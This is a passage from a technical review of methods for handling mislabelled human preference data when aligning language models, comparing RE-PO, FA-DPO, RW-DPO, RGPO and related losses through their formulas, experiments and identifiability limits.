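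2. Update the language model once, using the weighted loss.
3. Move the η of each annotator in the batch part of the way towards the average of that annotator's weights in the batch.

The third step updates each annotator's η with an exponential moving average, replacing it with (1 − α)η + α × (average w). In the main experiments every η starts at 0.9 and α is 0.1, the best of the settings the team tried. If an annotator's weights average 0.6 in the first batch, η falls from 0.9 to 0.87. By the seventh batch in which an annotator appears, the starting value contributes less than half of the estimate. The update uses the same α whether an annotator has one label in a batch or ten, so the estimates for people who label little vary more.

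One example shows that the E-step can detect a mislabeled pair. The prompt asked for only the category number of a text about a film. Both answers gave the right number, 13, but the rejected one added a sentence of explanation, while the chosen one went on to invent and solve many more problems, some of them incorrectly. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. If the annotator's reliability was 0.9, p was about 0.4%.

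#### Other training losses

Several rivals to DPO use other losses, and some of those don't define a probability, which the E-step needs. Cao and colleagues construct one. They compute the loss on the pair as recorded and the loss with the two answers swapped, and put the difference through the logistic function:

p = σ(loss if swapped − loss as recorded)

The table shows this for each of the four methods. L is the log-likelihood of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, D is L minus its value under the frozen starting model, and A is β times the difference in average log-likelihood per token between the two answers.

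| Method | Original loss | Margin that gives p |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log loss on βD | βD |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | squared distance between D and 1/(2β) | 2D/β |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | log loss on A minus a fixed gap γ | log σ(A − γ) − log σ(−A − γ) |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) | log loss on βL, minus the log-likelihood of the chosen answer | (β + 1)L |

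For DPO, the construction recovers the Bradley–Terry model. For IPO and CPO, the weighted loss that Cao and colleagues write is a log loss on a rescaled margin, which drops IPO's fixed target and CPO's extra reward for making the chosen answer likely. They acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original when the original loss is not a likelihood. Part of any gain over plain IPO could therefore come from the change of loss rather than the label weights.

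#### When nobody recorded who labelled what

Many datasets don't include annotator identities, so RE-PO assigns every label in them to a single virtual annotator and estimates one reliability, η, for the whole dataset. Cao and colleagues justify this by averaging. If half the labels come from someone with a reliability of 0.95 and half from someone with 0.65, the recorded labels are as probable as if they all came from one annotator with a reliability of 0.80. This holds if the two people label similar pairs.

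Using the average η still hides the difference between annotators. When the model favors neither response (p = 0.5), the careful annotator's label should get a weight of 0.95 and the careless one's 0.65, but both get 0.80. With a single η, the weights can differ only through p. On MultiPref, which does record annotator identities, RE-PO estimates a separate η for each of 227 people.

### FA-DPO

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of an error depends on the answers as well as the annotator. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each pair its own flip rate ε, which plays the part of 1 − η. A logistic regression predicts ε from three properties of the two answers:

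- **Length.** Long answers take more effort to judge.
- **Perplexity**, a measure of how improbable the language model finds a text. People tend to find high-perplexity text harder to follow.
- **Reward margin**, which indicates how easily the model can tell the answers apart.

For each property, the regression takes the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. Swapping the answers does not change these numbers, so the order in which a dataset stores the answers has no effect on the flip rate.

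FA-DPO puts the flip rate ε into the likelihood instead of computing a posterior weight. It minimises −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)), where p is the probability the language model gives to the recorded preference. Training alternates between fitting the regression that predicts ε for a set number of batches, with the language model frozen, and training the language model with the flip rates frozen. The regression is trained first, in a warm-up that relies on what the language model has learned early in training, before it starts to memorise errors. Raising ε on a pair lowers the loss only if p is below one half, so the regression learns which kinds of pairs have labels that the model's predictions tend to contradict.

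The symmetric features also limit what FA-DPO can learn. Suppose annotators always pick the longer answer. They are then wrong only when the shorter answer is better. FA-DPO can raise the flip rate for answers of very different lengths, but it has to use the same rate whichever answer is truly better, so it cannot represent a preference for longer answers.

### How hard each label pushes

The simplest way to compare these methods is to look at how strongly a label pushes the reward margin towards the recorded choice. As the margin grows, log p rises at a rate of 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at a rate of p. Ordinary training uses only the first term, so its push is 1 − p, which is largest when the model most firmly disagrees with the label. The weighted loss gives:

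push = w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p = w − p

FA-DPO reaches the same result without the weights. Xu and colleagues differentiate their loss with ε held constant, and the push is:

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / ((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Substituting the formula for w into w − p and simplifying gives (2η − 1)p(1 − p) / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)), which equals the FA-DPO expression when ε = 1 − η. Because RE-PO recomputes w at every step, the two methods apply the same gradient to a pair's margin whenever they assign the pair the same flip rate. They differ in how they estimate that rate. The quantity w − p also appears in the earlier Crowd-BT, whose online version updates scores after each comparison and raises the winner's score by its variance times w − p.

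The table compares the push for η = 0.8 with three alternatives. Label smoothing trains towards a fixed target, here 0.8, instead of 1, so its push is η − p. The remaining column shows R3M, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which adds a correction to the margin of each pair and a penalty of λ per unit of correction. The best correction has a closed form. It raises p to 1 − λ for any chosen answer where p is below that value, which caps the push at λ, here 0.2.

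| p | Ordinary (1 − p) | Label smoothing (η − p) | R3M (λ = 0.2) | RE-PO or FA-DPO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With η = 0.8, the push w − p peaks at one third, when p is also one third, and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. A label with p = 0.01 has about a thirty-fourth of the influence it would have in ordinary training. The method therefore removes almost all the damage from a wrong label, but it also removes almost all the correction from a right label when the model is mistaken.

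When η is above one half, w is always greater than p, so every label still pushes the model towards the recorded choice, if only weakly. The model ends up contradicting a wrong label because other pairs push harder the other way. Cao and colleagues write that the loss on a noisy label flips the direction of training towards the true preference, which isn't quite right in this case. The direction reverses only when η is below one half or, in FA-DPO, when ε is above one half.

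#### One reliability for each pair

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a separate reliability for each comparison. The likelihood and the push are the same as in Crowd-BT, except that w is computed from the pair's own reliability. Because there are as many reliabilities as labels, the best fit without some restraint on them would reverse every label that the model contradicts.

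RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and penalises any label reliability below 1. The penalty grows at first and then levels off, so the reliability of a strongly contradicted label can fall to 0, which makes the label count as its opposite. In the language-model experiments, a label keeps full reliability on the first pass unless its margin is more than 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero. At two deviations below, its reliability drops to 0.66. With those settings the reliabilities stay above one half, so RW-DPO weakens suspect labels without reversing any.

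Luo and colleagues measure margins in standard deviations because DPO margins have no natural scale. With β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, a D of 20 gives a margin of 0.2 and a p of only 0.55. For an annotator with η = 0.9, RE-PO's formula would then raise the label's weight only from 0.90 to 0.92. Margins also grow during training, so a fixed threshold on raw margins would flag more and more labels.

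### How preference pairs differ from labelled images

The label of a preference pair is the position of the preferred answer. Because the order of the answers is arbitrary, each position has a prior probability of one half, which is uninformative, whereas in an image dataset some classes, such as "cat", are more common than others. An annotator's confusion matrix also reduces to one number, η, unless the annotator favours a side. Toloka's *NoisyBradleyTerry*, a software tool for combining crowdsourced comparisons, handles that case by estimating both each worker's skill and their tendency to choose the left-hand item.

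The order of the two answers is arbitrary, but preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first, so a method that used the stored position as the class would give every example the same label. Luo and colleagues avoid this by ordering the answers with a hash of their text, which doesn't depend on the label.

Most pairs also have only one label, so the reward model's prediction has to take the place of a second one. At the start of training, its predictions carry no information about which labels are correct, and if p is 0.5 on every pair, the reliabilities stay at their initial values. They begin to change once the model has learned enough for its predictions to match some labels better than others.

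When several people have labelled each pair, a developer can estimate the true labels before training the reward model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, run EM with a confusion matrix for each annotator and allow a tie as a possible true preference. They keep the most probable label for each pair, drop the predicted ties, and give more weight in training to pairs on which the annotators agree. Their E-step doesn't use the reward model's predictions, so those predictions can't outweigh the annotators' labels.

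The biggest difference is that the true preference is itself uncertain. With training, a good classifier should become certain that a clear photo of a cat shows a cat. In the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard account, in which an annotator's liking for each answer is a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. The latent true label is the outcome of this random draw, and label noise may then flip it.

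Suppose the higher-scoring answer has a 70% chance of being preferred and annotators report the true preference 80% of the time. Out of 100 labels, about 38 will favour the lower-scoring answer, 24 of them correctly and 14 by mistake. Replacing all 38 with the model's prediction would therefore remove more real preferences than errors. The same replacement is sensible for clear photos, where the model's predicted label might have a 99% chance of being correct. With equally reliable annotators, about 21 labels in 100 would then contradict the model, and 20 of them would be errors.

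Some researchers leave out the separate flip. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), a worker's reliability multiplies the reward margin, so a less reliable worker behaves as though the answers were closer in quality. The method also uses EM, but its hidden variables only turn the logistic loss into a quadratic one, and it assigns no label a probability of being wrong. The two models make similar predictions on close pairs. At a margin of 1, a worker with a multiplier of 0.5 picks the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a worker with η = 0.8 does so 64% of the time. At a margin of 6, the figures are 95% and 80%. The flip model describes people better if they misjudge even obvious pairs. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that they do, since people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

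### Model Bootstrapped EM becomes label smoothing

In Model Bootstrapped EM, the method of Khetan and colleagues, the posterior for each item depends only on the annotator's confusion matrix and the class frequencies. For preference pairs in random order, both frequencies are one half, and an annotator with no position bias has the same reliability in both directions. The posterior weight is then:

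w = ½η / (½η + ½(1 − η)) = η

Unless an annotator favours one side, all their labels get the same weight, whatever the answers are. Putting w = η into the weighted loss gives −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p), which is label smoothing with a target of η. Developers normally choose one target for the whole dataset, but here each annotator's target is estimated from the data. A careful annotator might have a target of 0.95, which pulls the margin towards 2.94, and a careless one a target of 0.6, which pulls it towards 0.41. An annotator who favours one side needs two targets, one for each choice. If someone picks the left answer 95% of the time when the left is better, but the right answer only 40% of the time when the right is better, their left choices get a weight of 0.61 and their right choices 0.89.

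Smoothing ignores the model's prediction for the individual pair, which makes a large difference when a label is probably wrong. For the annotator who preferred "That's a tough one" to real advice on studying, with η = 0.9 and p = 0.02, ordinary training pushes the margin towards that choice with a strength of 0.98, smoothing with 0.88, and RE-PO with 0.14. If p is 0.95, smoothing pulls the margin back by 0.05 because p exceeds its target of 0.9, while RE-PO still pushes it forward by 0.04. Smoothing therefore keeps the shrunken margins that label noise causes, whereas the flip likelihood attributes some of the contradictory labels to annotator error, so the reward model can remain confident.

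Luo and colleagues point out that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on −log(ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)). With η = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 1.86 and the other is 1.35, and the gap grows without limit as p approaches zero. RE-PO begins close to label smoothing, because w is close to η while the model's probabilities are near one half. It moves away from label smoothing as the probabilities for particular pairs move away from one half.

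## What do experiments on preference data show?

Experiments need to show that RE-PO's estimated weights work better than label smoothing's fixed target. They also need to compare RE-PO with other losses designed for noisy preferences, four of which appear repeatedly.

cDPO (conservative DPO) is label smoothing applied to DPO, with a target of 1 − ε, where ε is one assumed flip rate for the whole dataset.

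rDPO (robust DPO) also assumes a single flip rate, but it adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the push of every label. Suppose 20 of 100 similar pairs have wrong labels, and the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.7. In ordinary training, the 80 correct labels push the margin up by 80 × 0.3 = 24 and the wrong ones push it down by 20 × 0.7 = 14, for a net push of 10. With 100 correct labels the push would be 30. rDPO adds 0.33 to each push, and the net becomes 80 × 0.63 − 20 × 1.03, which is 30 again. The correction is right on average, but each wrong label now pushes harder than before.

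ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with a weight for each pair. It can discard a suspicious pair but never reverses its label, and it uses rejection sampling to make up for some of the lost information. Hölder-DPO does not need the flip rate as an input. A label's influence fades towards zero as the model's predictions conflict with it more strongly, much as in RE-PO.

### RE-PO on two chat models

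Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open chat models, on pairs of answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The data did not identify annotators, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability for each dataset. They added RE-PO to four losses and scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model acts as judge and compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a version of GPT-4. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

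| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothed | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothed | Llama: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average. Label smoothing made almost no difference on average, though it beat RE-PO for SimPO on Llama and for CPO on Mistral. rDPO and Hölder-DPO scored 37.3 and 39.3 on Llama, below plain DPO.

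The smaller gains could be chance, since a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, even before counting differences between training runs. The largest gain, from 28.5 to 35.5, is probably overstated because Cao and colleagues' chosen settings had the best length-controlled score in a comparison on this same benchmark. The other starting reliabilities and update rates they tried scored between 30.1 and 33.4, still roughly two to five points above plain DPO.

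MultiPref is a better test because RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability for each of the dataset's 227 annotators. On this dataset, RE-PO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were almost the same with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge.

RE-PO's reliability estimates are harder to believe. Most of the 227 annotators scored close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Huang and colleagues ran EM on the same annotators' votes and got an average of 0.646, with most people between 0.5 and 0.8. Their scale is harsher because they count a tie as a third possible answer, but near-perfect reliability is still hard to reconcile with how often MultiPref's annotators disagree. RE-PO compares each annotator with a language model that is learning from that annotator's labels, which inflates the agreement. The estimates can still be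 useful if they rank annotators correctly.

Cao and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates against known values. They treated GPT-4o's choices on UltraFeedback pairs as the truth, made copies of the dataset for simulated annotators, and corrupted a controlled share of the labels. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with RE-PO. The estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability as the noise rose. With two annotators, the estimate for the untouched copy stayed steady while the estimate for the corrupted copy fell. This shows that the update rule works when a model can learn the true preferences despite the noise, but it provides much less evidence about mistakes that depend on the content of the answers.

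### FA-DPO and flips that follow a rule

Xu and colleagues simulated errors of that kind. They trained Pythia-1B, an older model with about a billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's comparisons in which the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. They measured accuracy, the share of clean test pairs that the model's implied scores rank correctly. They also measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's answer better than the answer from the model before preference training.

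| Data and method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.22 | 51.87 | 67.00 | 64.35 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.05 | 70.77 | 66.85 | 69.80 |
| HH Golden, DPO | 98.89 | 58.63 | 87.00 | 26.85 |
| HH Golden, FA-DPO | 99.61 | 98.83 | 88.70 | 78.60 |

With 40% of preference labels flipped, the other robust losses were at best slightly more accurate than DPO. ROPO reached 54.07% on UltraFeedback and 62.00% on HH Golden, and rDPO fell below DPO on both. Results were similar with larger models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.87% accuracy on UltraFeedback with FA-DPO and 64.96% with DPO at the same flip rate.

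These gaps depend heavily on how Xu and colleagues made the flips. They randomly initialised a logistic regression on the kinds of features FA-DPO uses, including length, and tuned it until the share of labels with a flip probability above 0.8 reached the target. They then reversed all of those labels. This fixed rule therefore flipped the labels of similar pairs together.

FA-DPO then had to learn this rule, but in these runs its flip model received only the length features. Xu and colleagues imposed this restriction to imitate practice, where an estimated flip model won't match the real cause of errors. The mismatch was small. The learned flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones and 0.95 with the average length of the two answers, so the simulated errors were close to a rule about length. cDPO and rDPO cannot express such a rule because they assume one flip rate for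 every pair.

The runs without added flips are closer to real use because the only errors are those already in the data. In these runs, FA-DPO with all its features raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 4.8 points over DPO, but the win rate did not improve.

### Estimating the labels before training

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs EM on several people's votes before training starts. They tested it on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each annotation's position in the record as a separate annotator. The baseline used the same votes but weighted every annotator equally.

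The experiments covered Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with DPO, SimPO and IPO on both datasets, which gives twelve comparisons. RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all twelve, by a median of 2.4 points. In ten of them, it also raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate rose from 35.55 to 38.30 and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.70 to 46.60.

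RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's raw win rate from 31.61 to 12.31, and RGPO brought it back to only 25.60. DPO on HelpSteer2 also left both models with lower length-controlled win rates than they had before training. RGPO lifted Llama just above its starting point, but Qwen stayed below its own (46.42 against 49.12), so skipping DPO on this dataset would have been better for Qwen.

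Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. In the DPO run on Llama, they alone accounted for 1.9 of the 2.75 points gained, while weighting pairs by agreement alone added only 0.2. RGPO also dropped more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% under equal voting), which left 7,424 training pairs instead of 9,177. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out doubtful pairs.

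Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by filtering on the annotators' own confidence ratings, which raised the length-controlled score only to 36.08. But their filter removed just 4% of the annotations, and a fairer control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does.

### Re-tests by other teams

The best check on RE-PO comes from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which proposes a rival method of the same name. PLC-DPO treats each label as correct, flipped or a tie. It compares a pair's margin with the recent average, turns the result into weights for the three cases, and uses those weights to mix three losses. Cho and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared each method with plain DPO on seven sets of test prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over the seven sets, where 50 means no better than DPO.

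| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3 | 46.4 | 45.5 |
| rDPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| RE-PO | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

RE-PO was slightly better than DPO on the two smaller models and clearly worse on the largest. This suggests that RE-PO's gains depend on the training setup. It does not refute Cao and colleagues, because researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own.

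The choice of β may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues, who followed Cho and colleagues' protocol, used β = 0.01, which keeps RE-PO close to label smoothing. Label smoothing did worse than DPO on all three models. But this does not explain why RE-PO beat label smoothing by seven points on the smallest model.

### Better win rates with lower accuracy

Luo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of UltraFeedback labels at random, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured win rate and accuracy. For the win rate, a reward model compared each model with one trained by DPO on the unflipped data. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

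| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 29.9 | – | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 40.0 | – | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 55.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the methods that correct individual labels, kept their win rates as the noise rose, but they ranked clean test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. cDPO had the best accuracy and the worst win rate. The two measures also diverged in Xu and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, where DPO's accuracy fell almost to chance while its win rate hardly changed. A higher win rate therefore can't establish that a method would produce a better reward model, since a reward model is used to rank answers.

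It's also doubtful that the methods improved win rates by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. Even with 30% of labels flipped, only half of the pairs it flagged were flipped ones. Some of the others may have been mislabeled in UltraFeedback already, but the comparison with PLC-DPO raises the same doubt. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped pairs equally, at least when Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the final model, while RW-DPO corrected flipped pairs 2.4 to 3.2 times as strongly as the rest. The two methods still had nearly the same win rate, and both beat DPO even without flipped labels.

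The amount of training is another possible cause. On unflipped labels, a second pass through the data raised plain DPO's win rate from 37.8 to 50.0, more than most of the gaps between methods. The models were still improving quickly, so a loss that changes them faster has an advantage when the amount of training is fixed.

### AI judges and small models

AI models judge all these win-rate tests, which is a particular problem for methods that use a language model to decide which human labels are wrong. If that model and the judge both prefer fluent or confident answers, discarding human labels that conflict with that preference would look like an improvement. Adding a second AI judge is a weak safeguard because AI judges tend to agree with one another more than with people. Blind comparisons by human readers would be stronger evidence, but the experiments described here don't include any for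 these four methods.

None of the models has more than about eight billion parameters, and many developers now train far larger ones. Larger models may need less help with random errors. In Wu's label-swapping experiment, the larger reward model's margins shrank more slowly. Huang and colleagues expect size to help less when annotators' preferences conflict systematically.

### Tests on separate reward models

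RE-PO, FA-DPO and RGPO were all tested by training a language model directly, and few tests use a separate reward model. Those available mostly show how much accuracy a correction would have to recover. Wu's smaller reward model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences and replaces some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, and to 75.7% with half of them random. A random label is correct about half the time, so these conditions correspond to flip rates of very roughly 12% and 25%. A method that corrected every random error could be expected to gain about four percentage points in the first case and nine in the second.

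*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) combines label correction with repeated retraining of a separate reward model, which scores the individual steps of solutions to maths problems. Unlike human preferences, these problems have known answers that provide an outside check on the labels.

Luo and colleagues' simulations come closest to a direct test. They fitted the simplest form of reward model, a logistic regression that scores answers from a list of features, and they knew the true weight of every feature. One of the methods they compared uses the same likelihood as RE-PO, with a single flip rate for all pairs. They measured the overall error in the feature weights and the angle between the estimated and true weights, but only the angle affects how the model ranks answers.

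With 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random, this likelihood reduced the overall error by 39% compared with ordinary training, but the angle barely changed, from 21.9 to 21.4 degrees. Random flips had mainly shrunk the margins, and the correction restored them without improving the ranking much. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the angle fell only from 33.9 to 32.7 degrees. With no flips, however, the overall error was nearly twice that of ordinary training, because the method assumed that some labels were wrong.

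The ranking improved much more when the simulated annotators made mistakes only on clear-cut pairs, as someone might by clicking the wrong button. The angle fell from 8.6 to 5.3 degrees, compared with 4.5 degrees for a model trained on correct labels.

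## Can an annotator's mistake be told apart from a close call?

Correcting labels can hurt if the method assumes mistakes that nobody made, as happened in Luo and colleagues' simulations without flips. A method therefore has to estimate the flip rate from the labels. This is hard because a split vote can mean either that some annotators made mistakes or that the two answers are close in quality.

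### One split vote, many explanations

Suppose a large number of equally reliable annotators compare answers A and B, and 70% choose A. The probability of an observed label for A is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), where p is the probability that A is truly preferred. Each row of the table makes this equal to 0.7:

| Annotator reliability (η) | Probability that A is truly preferred (p) | Margin of A over B | Posterior weight of a vote for B |
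|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

A parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Neither η nor p is identifiable here, because different settings of the two explain the votes equally well, and more votes would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. The choice of row matters a lot in training, because every vote for B records a real preference if η is 1 but is a mistake if η is 0.7.

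Rearranging the formula shows what the votes do determine:

2 × (share choosing A) − 1 = (2η − 1)(2p − 1)

The left side is 0.4, so any two factors whose product is 0.4 fit equally well. But if annotators are right more often than not, the flip rate can't exceed 30%, because a higher rate would bring the share below 70% even with p = 1. If the flip rate is the same on every pair, the pair with the most agreement sets the limit, so a pair with 95% agreement caps it at 5%.

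The product also stays the same if both factors change sign, which gives a mirror solution with every reward and every reliability reversed. In the example, η = 0.25 and p = 0.1 also predict that 70% will choose A. No amount of data can rule out the mirror solution, so we need an assumption about the annotators. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that, for annotators with a single reliability each who label the same items, it's enough to know that one of them is right more than half the time. Crowd-BT and RE-PO start every reliability well above one half, but the mirror solution still fits the data equally well.

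### Checking whether the scores add up

Comparisons among three answers contain more information, because reward margins add up. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 2 more than C. With η = 0.8, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 63.9% of annotators choose A over B, 63.9% choose B over C, and 72.8% choose A over C.

Someone who assumed no flips would infer a margin of 0.57 from 63.9%, double it to get 1.14 for A over C, and expect 75.7% to choose A. The observed share is 2.9 percentage points lower, because with a 20% flip rate no share can rise above 80%, however large the margin.

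Detecting a gap of that size takes a lot of data. If the other two shares were known exactly, the gap would equal two standard errors after about 940 comparisons of A with C. If all three shares had to be estimated, reaching two standard errors would take about 2,300 comparisons of each pair, or roughly 7,000 in total. Even then, a test with that threshold would miss the gap about half the time.

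Clear pairs are much more informative because flips are easiest to see where annotators should all agree. With true margins of 3 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, the gap is 12 percentage points, and about 60 comparisons of each pair are enough.

Preference datasets rarely include this kind of repetition, and a prompt with only two answers has no third answer to check against. A reward model can pool evidence across prompts, but if the network is flexible enough to give every prompt its own reward margin, it can fit any set of preference shares without assuming any flipped labels.

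The check also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of an annotator who isn't fully committed to the task. In one, the annotator sometimes labels at random. Someone who pays attention to 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest has η = 0.8, since half the guesses are right. In the other, a multiplier between 0 and 1 shrinks the reward margin.

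Comparing three answers can't detect the second kind of carelessness, which multiplies all of a worker's margins by the same number, because the margins still add up. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses this model and points out that multiplying every reward by c and dividing every worker's multiplier by c leaves the likelihood unchanged. Its algorithm rescales the rewards to a standard size after each round, which fixes the scale by convention. This doesn't fix the sign, because c = −1 reverses every sign and gives the same likelihood. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer raise the likelihood, but that point may not be the true solution.

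Real comparisons don't clearly favour either model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* also tested both on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The multiplier model ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT, which uses flips, and 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Ranking accuracy is a crude way to compare models of error, but these figures suggest that a developer would struggle to choose between them from their results.

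### What overlapping annotators add

Having several people label the same pairs can help, depending on what "truly preferred" means. In Dawid and Skene's model, each pair has one hidden correct label that everyone labelling it is trying to report. If two people labelled each of many pairs like the one in the table, they would then agree 100% of the time if η is 1, 62.5% if η is 0.75 and 58% if η is 0.7. We could therefore use their agreement rate to tell which row of the table applies.

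But if each person's true preference is a separate random draw, as in the standard account of the Bradley–Terry model, there is no shared correct label. Each person independently chooses A with probability 0.7, so two people agree 58% of the time in every row, and their agreement rate gives no information beyond the 70% share.

Overlap still shows annotators' relative reliability. Suppose one annotator chooses the favourite on 74% of a set of similar pairs and another does so on 62%. By the product formula, 2η − 1 must be twice as large for the first annotator as for the second. Their reliabilities could be 1 and 0.75, or 0.9 and 0.7. If we knew one annotator's reliability, we could calculate the other's.

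Training a classifier along with the annotators' error rates runs into the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, the labels determine only the product of each confusion matrix and the classifier's predictions. Many different combinations give the same product. The solution becomes unique, apart from the order of the classes, if two conditions hold:

- Some items in each class are anchor points, meaning that their correct label is certain.
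- For each class, some annotator recognises its items almost without fail.

Adding a term to the loss that favours widely spread predictions removes the need for expert annotators, but not for anchor points.

In preference data, an anchor point would be a pair in which one answer is certainly better, such as a correct reply next to gibberish. For such a pair p = 1, so the share of annotators who choose the better answer equals their reliability, η. But people are less consistent on close pairs, so an η measured on obvious pairs may be too high for the rest.

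### Assumptions about what causes mistakes

The problem gets harder if the flip rate can differ from pair to pair. The reward model could then set p to 0.8, 0.9 or 0.99 for the pair in the table, and some flip rate would make each value fit. If the flip rate can exceed one half, the model could even prefer B and still fit. Pan and colleagues note in *CleanRM* that flip rates that vary across samples generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so they add a few trusted labels.

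Without trusted labels, telling a mistake from a close call requires assumptions about how errors arise. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that assumes each annotator's error pattern is the same for all items, with occasional exceptions. Under that assumption, two annotators can be enough to identify the true classifier.

Another option is to specify the cause of the errors in advance. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes FactorBT, a model in which an annotator responds partly to the quality of the answers and partly to irrelevant features, such as their position on the screen. This works for screen position because position has no effect on an answer's quality. Length is harder to classify, because a longer answer may cover more or may only look more thorough. A method that treats length as irrelevant will discard some real preferences, and one that treats it as relevant will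 keep some of the bias.

In a toy setting with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered both the combined preferences and each annotator's own, without a record of who had labelled what. This relied on choosing the correct model of how the annotators behave, which developers don't know in practice.

### What the theorems about RE-PO and FA-DPO prove

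Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimate of an annotator's reliability converges to the true value from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. They assume unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning that its probability for every preference is exactly right. They also assume that the true probabilities aren't all one half.

The proof keeps the reward model fixed and varies only η. The log-likelihood is then strictly concave in η, so repeated updates climb to its single peak, which Cao and colleagues show is at the true reliability. In the example, this amounts to being given p = 0.9 and solving for η = 0.75. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the correct p.

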